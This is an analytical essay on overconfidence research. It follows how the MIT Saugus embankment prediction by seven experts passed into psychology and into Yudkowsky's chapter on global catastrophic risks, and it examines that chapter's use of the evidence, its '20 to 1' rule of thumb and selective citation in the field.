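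Other comparisons had similar results. Önkal and colleagues (2003) found that professional currency forecasters made better point predictions than well-informed amateurs, but both groups' 90% intervals contained the actual exchange rate between 40% and 56% of the time. Yates, McDaniel and Brown (1991) found that graduate students of finance were more overconfident about share prices than undergraduates, although the two groups' predictions were very similar. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* suggests that experience might increase overconfidence because some kinds of it raise confidence without raising accuracy.

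When McKenzie and colleagues described the task to 136 other students, the students predicted that experts would have a hit rate of about 75% on the percentage questions, far above the actual 44%. Their prediction for novices, 48%, was much closer to the novices' actual rate. A client who hires an expert for a reliable range is likely to overestimate the expert's hit rate too.

These results need care when applied to Saugus. The students and professionals answered factual questions about places and companies they knew, not the kind of questions they dealt with at work. But the MIT audience had come to a specialist symposium on how foundations deform, and probably included many capable engineers. The contrast at Saugus was partly between people who had studied the problem at length and people who had not.

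Still, the trade-off between accuracy and width could produce a large gap in hit rates on a single occasion. Suppose an expert is typically within 3 ft of the truth and gives a range of 3 ft either way, while a less prepared engineer is typically within 6 ft and gives a range of 6 ft either way. Over many embankments they would have the same hit rate. But if unusual clay at one site puts both of them 5 ft out, only the less prepared engineer's range will contain the true value. The average expert at MIT was only about 3 ft too low, so this explanation works only if the experts' ranges were narrow. Nobody can test it without knowing the widths of the audience's ranges.

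## How the result reached Yudkowsky's chapter on global risks

The embankment result passed from engineering into psychology, and then into writing about human extinction. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein used it in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980) to argue that specialists, like the public, misjudge risks. Their chapter came out in 1982 in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, a collection of research on mental shortcuts and the errors they cause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, repeated the result in a chapter drafted in 2006 and published in 2008.

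### The embankment beside mechanics and reactors

Slovic and colleagues wanted to explain why the public and technical experts disagreed sharply about hazards such as nuclear power. They argued against leaving decisions to the experts alone, partly because experts who have to go beyond their data "may be as prone to overconfidence as lay people". The embankment prediction was one of several examples they gave.

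Another was their own experiment with a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. The diagram listed reasons why a car might not start under six headings, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus "all other problems". Some people saw the whole diagram, and others saw a version without the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Everyone estimated what share of failures fell under each heading. People with the shortened diagram should have moved the missing causes' whole share to "all other problems", but they moved only a fraction of it.

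| Who estimated | "Other" on the full diagram | "Other" on the shortened diagram | What the second figure should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Car mechanics | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as "almost as insensitive as lay persons" to the missing branches. That is a little unfair, because the mechanics accounted for about 41% of the missing share and the students only 16%, although the difference is uncertain with just 29 mechanics. The mechanics also gave no ranges. They forgot causes, which may lead to narrow ranges but is a different error from giving ranges that are too narrow.

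The reactor example concerned the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 government-sponsored estimate of the chance that the core of an American nuclear reactor would melt. Slovic and colleagues objected that its analysts had set their ranges by a method that experiments had shown to produce overconfidence. In an official review in 1978, the Lewis Committee was "certain that the error bands are understated", but could not say by how much. It blamed inadequate data, poor statistics and inconsistent handling of uncertainty through the calculations. These faults could occur even if every expert were well calibrated, and the committee did not compare the ranges with outcomes.

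The embankment was a more direct test, because the experts had given ranges and MIT had measured the answer. Slovic and colleagues printed a plot of the seven ranges beside a plot of physicists' estimates of the electron's mass. The error bars on those estimates had also missed the true value.

### Two nearly identical sentences

Yudkowsky describes the embankment prediction in two sentences of *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. Apart from punctuation, 42 consecutive words match the 1980 draft by Slovic and colleagues. In both texts, the engineers had to "specify confidence bounds around this estimate", the 50% requirement has almost the same wording, and the next sentence begins with "None of the bounds specified by". Slovic and colleagues put "internationally known" in quotation marks, presumably because the phrase was not theirs, but Yudkowsky omits the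 marks. He also misspells Vanmarcke's name.

Yudkowsky lists the 1976 conference paper among his references, but his wording suggests that he took the example from the psychologists' chapter. A page earlier, he quotes at length from that chapter's discussion of overconfidence, which includes the embankment example.

In the August draft of his chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) recalls coming across an overconfidence result online, described casually and without references. He was so incredulous that he contacted the author to ask whether it was real. The author referred him to *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, which is how he found the book. Yudkowsky cut this passage before publication.

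Neither text mentions that the experts' best estimates were only 3.1 ft too low on average, or that 16 of the 26 audience members gave ranges that contained the answer. Neither points out that the seven predictions are not independent tests, because they all concern the same failure. A careful reader can see from Slovic and colleagues' plot how far each range was from the truth, but Yudkowsky's chapter has no plot.

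The retelling also changed the question. In both texts, the engineers predict "the height of an embankment" that would make the clay fail, but they were asked how much soil MIT would have to add to a 40 ft bank. Measured as total height, their average prediction was only about 5% too low, yet a reader will probably imagine that the seven experts could not say how high a bank the clay would support.

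The audience's result would have complicated the argument in *Facts vs. Fears*. It fits the claim that expertise doesn't protect against overconfidence, since the invited experts did worse than people with less time to prepare. But it fits poorly with the claim that nearly everybody sets ranges too narrow.

### What the example is for

Yudkowsky was writing for people who estimate the chance of a global catastrophe. He begins with an invented expert on "Substance P", an explosive that would wreck the planet if a strong enough radio signal set it off. The expert, who has studied it for thirty years, puts the threshold at about 4,000 terawatts and is 98% confident that it lies between 500 and 80,000. When someone suggests 10 terawatts, he says that is impossible.

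Section 5.10 of the chapter gives reasons to distrust that reply. Yudkowsky quotes an experiment in which people judged which of two causes of death was more common and stated the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. He also describes Alpert and Raiffa's students, whose extreme ranges missed the true value far too often. He then turns from ordinary people guessing at unfamiliar facts to experts, writing that "Similar failure rates have been found for experts", and cites the embankment prediction and the study of physicians and pneumonia.

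Yudkowsky's word "similar" is hard to justify. The students' surprise rates he has just listed run from 19% to 47%, for ranges that were supposed to contain nearly every true value. The engineers' surprise rate was 100%, for ranges that were supposed to contain the true value half the time. The results aren't similar relative to the expected rates either, since a surprise rate of 40% is twenty times the expected rate for a 98% interval, while even 100% is only twice the expected rate for a 50% interval.

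The difference matters because people can misjudge the middle of a distribution and its extremes by different amounts. If errors follow a normal curve, Alpert and Raiffa's students would have had to make their 50% intervals about one and a half times as wide, but their 98% intervals about three times as wide. Yudkowsky is writing about the extremes, such as the 10 terawatts that the expert rules out, while the engineers' 50% intervals concern the middle.

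Hynes and Vanmarcke had another result that would have suited Yudkowsky better. Four of the seven engineers, or 57%, gave a minimum and maximum that did not contain the answer. When Alpert and Raiffa asked students for a minimum and maximum, the true value fell outside the range 47% of the time. The two figures are similar and measure the same thing, although the engineers' figure is based on only one embankment.

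The same section has stronger evidence from a study in which Buehler and colleagues asked students for the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure they would finish an academic project. Only 13% finished by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date and 45% by their 99% date. Each student had a separate project, so a single unusual event could not easily have made them all late. The students were predicting something they knew well, though they were not experts in the sense Yudkowsky needed.

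### "A million to one"

In his conclusion Yudkowsky turns the research into a rule of thumb. When an expert puts the odds against something at a million to one without actuarial data (records of how often such things have happened) or a well-confirmed model, Yudkowsky thinks the odds are "probably more like 20 to 1". He adds that this is not an exact conversion. Odds of 20 to 1 mean a chance of nearly 5%, almost 50,000 times the expert's figure.

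He gives no source for the figure of 20 to 1, but it is a fair summary of how often people were right when they felt almost certain in the experiment on causes of death and its two follow-ups. In the first experiment, answers given at odds of a million to one or more were right 90% of the time, or 9 to 1. In the second, the experimenters first explained probability and calibration, and such answers were right 96% of the time, or 24 to 1. In the third, on general knowledge, they were right 94% of the time, or about 16 to 1.

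But they were lay people choosing between two answers, so guessing would have been right half the time. The disasters that experts dismiss are usually rare anyway. Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when its reservoir first fills. If an engineer put the odds at a million to one against failure for every new dam, the engineer would understate the danger by a factor of more than 3,000, but someone who substituted 20 to 1 would overstate it by a factor of about 14. How far to correct an expert depends on how common the event is, which can't be learned from overconfidence research alone.

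None of the seven engineers who made predictions about the embankment gave odds of a million to one. Their missed 50% intervals may be a reason to suspect that experts also underrate remote possibilities, but they don't show by how much.

Yudkowsky's exception for predictions based on long records or a precisely confirmed model is sensible. A lottery ticket can have a one in a hundred million chance of winning, and he points out that ticket sellers would go broke if that calculation were badly wrong. The engineers' predictions fall outside the exception because, although they had a formula for stability, the clay strength they put into it came from uncertain tests and corrections. Their failure is consistent with his rule but doesn't test it, because nobody at Saugus made a rival prediction from such records or such a model.

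The weather forecasters are a better guide, and they suggest that his exception is too narrow. They set their temperature ranges by judgment rather than strict calculation, yet the ranges contained the actual temperature about as often as they should have. Experts who answer the same question every day and soon learn whether they were right may deserve more trust than his rule gives them. This doesn't apply to people estimating the chance of human extinction, because they get no such feedback.

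For that purpose, his examples from physics are more relevant. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated by several independent methods that the Earth could not be as much as 40 million years old. In both cases the arithmetic was sound but the model left something out, as the shortened fault tree did. He chose these examples because they were failures, so they can't show how often physicists go wrong, but they show how a careful calculation can be wrong by more than its stated error.

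### Yudkowsky's own warnings

Yudkowsky calls calibration research "dangerous knowledge" because people are tempted to apply it only to their opponents. Someone who learns that experts are overconfident, and then discounts only the experts they already disagree with, becomes harder to persuade and ends up worse off than before. For this reason he discusses overconfidence only after confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. He cites experiments by Taber and Lodge in which politically knowledgeable people were more prone to this kind of bias, because they knew more that they could use against unwelcome arguments.

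Yudkowsky also tells readers to show that an opponent has the facts wrong before alleging a bias. He asks, "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" By that standard, a critic has to find a mistake in the physics to refute a physicist's estimate, and can't do it by mentioning seven engineers at MIT. He doubts that an expert on biases who can't read the equations could check the work of physicists who know nothing about biases, and would rather have one person with both skills.

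The warning also applies to pessimists. Experts whose ranges are too narrow should widen them in both directions. For Substance P, that makes a threshold of 10 terawatts more believable, but also one of 200,000 terawatts, which would make the explosive safer than the expert thinks.

Yudkowsky uses one of his own forecasts as an example. He had once given a 90% chance that someone would develop artificial intelligence between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 as the most likely year. By 2006 he thought this "complete gibberish" and could not say where he had got the numbers. At the end of 2026, the forecast has failed if "artificial intelligence" meant AI that matches people at everything, though AI systems already prove famous open conjectures and finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Even a clear failure would be weak evidence about his calibration, since one in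 ten forecasts made with 90% confidence should fail. He had a better reason for withdrawing it, which was that he had no basis for such a narrow range.

### Which results people cite

Jay Christensen-Szalanski, who co-wrote the pneumonia study that Yudkowsky cites alongside the embankment prediction, later criticized how psychologists chose their evidence. In 1984 he and Lee Roy Beach reported that researchers cited studies of poor judgment more often than studies of good judgment. If so, someone who learns about the subject by following citations will think people's judgment is worse than the studies as a whole suggest.

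Evans (1984), in *In defense of the citation bias in the judgment literature*, replied that they had left out research on deductive reasoning, where they would have had trouble finding enough reports of good performance to make the comparison. This is a fair point against treating every imbalance as a bias, because people will naturally cite failures more often in a field where failure is usual. But research on ranges is not such a field, since the weather forecasters and auditors did well. Robins and Craik (1993) returned to the question in *Is There a Citation Bias in the Judgment and Decision Literature?*

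Other fields besides psychology have this problem. Gøtzsche's *Citation bias* quotes a review by Duyx and colleagues that put the citation advantage of articles with positive findings at "about 1.3 to 3.7 times".

The embankment is an unusually clear case of selective citation because both results appeared in the same paper. Hynes and Vanmarcke reported that the invited panel failed and the audience did well, but the psychologists passed on only the panel's failure. Slovic and colleagues had an innocent reason to leave out the audience, since they were writing about experts and its members were not on the invited panel. Yudkowsky may never have known there was an audience. Christian, writing for engineers in 2007, gave both results.

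In *Prejudices about Bias* (1985), Baruch Fischhoff, one of the three researchers who introduced the embankment prediction to psychology, sets out the general objections to findings of bias: that the methods were bad, that the researchers held people to the wrong standard, or that the errors make little difference to events. Critics could raise all of these about the embankment prediction, since it was tested against a single outcome, the experts may have preferred an informative range to a safe one, and a safety factor would have covered the error in a real design.

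In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, Davies and Roy-Stang (2025) set out to extend Yudkowsky's chapter to the people who develop and regulate AI. Their section on overconfidence relies on Alpert and Raiffa and on a 2023 study by Soll and colleagues, but does not mention the embankment. They imagine an analyst who is 98% confident that AI will surpass human intelligence between 5 and 100 years from now, and warn that the true chance of a date outside that range is probably more than 2%. They recommend calibration training and relying more on measured trends and outside evaluations than on individual judgment.

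Davies and Roy-Stang leave out the embankment example and so avoid its problems, but they don't replace it with another study of experts. They apply findings about people in general directly to AI developers and policymakers, a step Yudkowsky had defended by citing the seven engineers. They do suggest research into why some people, such as the unusually accurate forecasters known as superforecasters, are much better calibrated than others.
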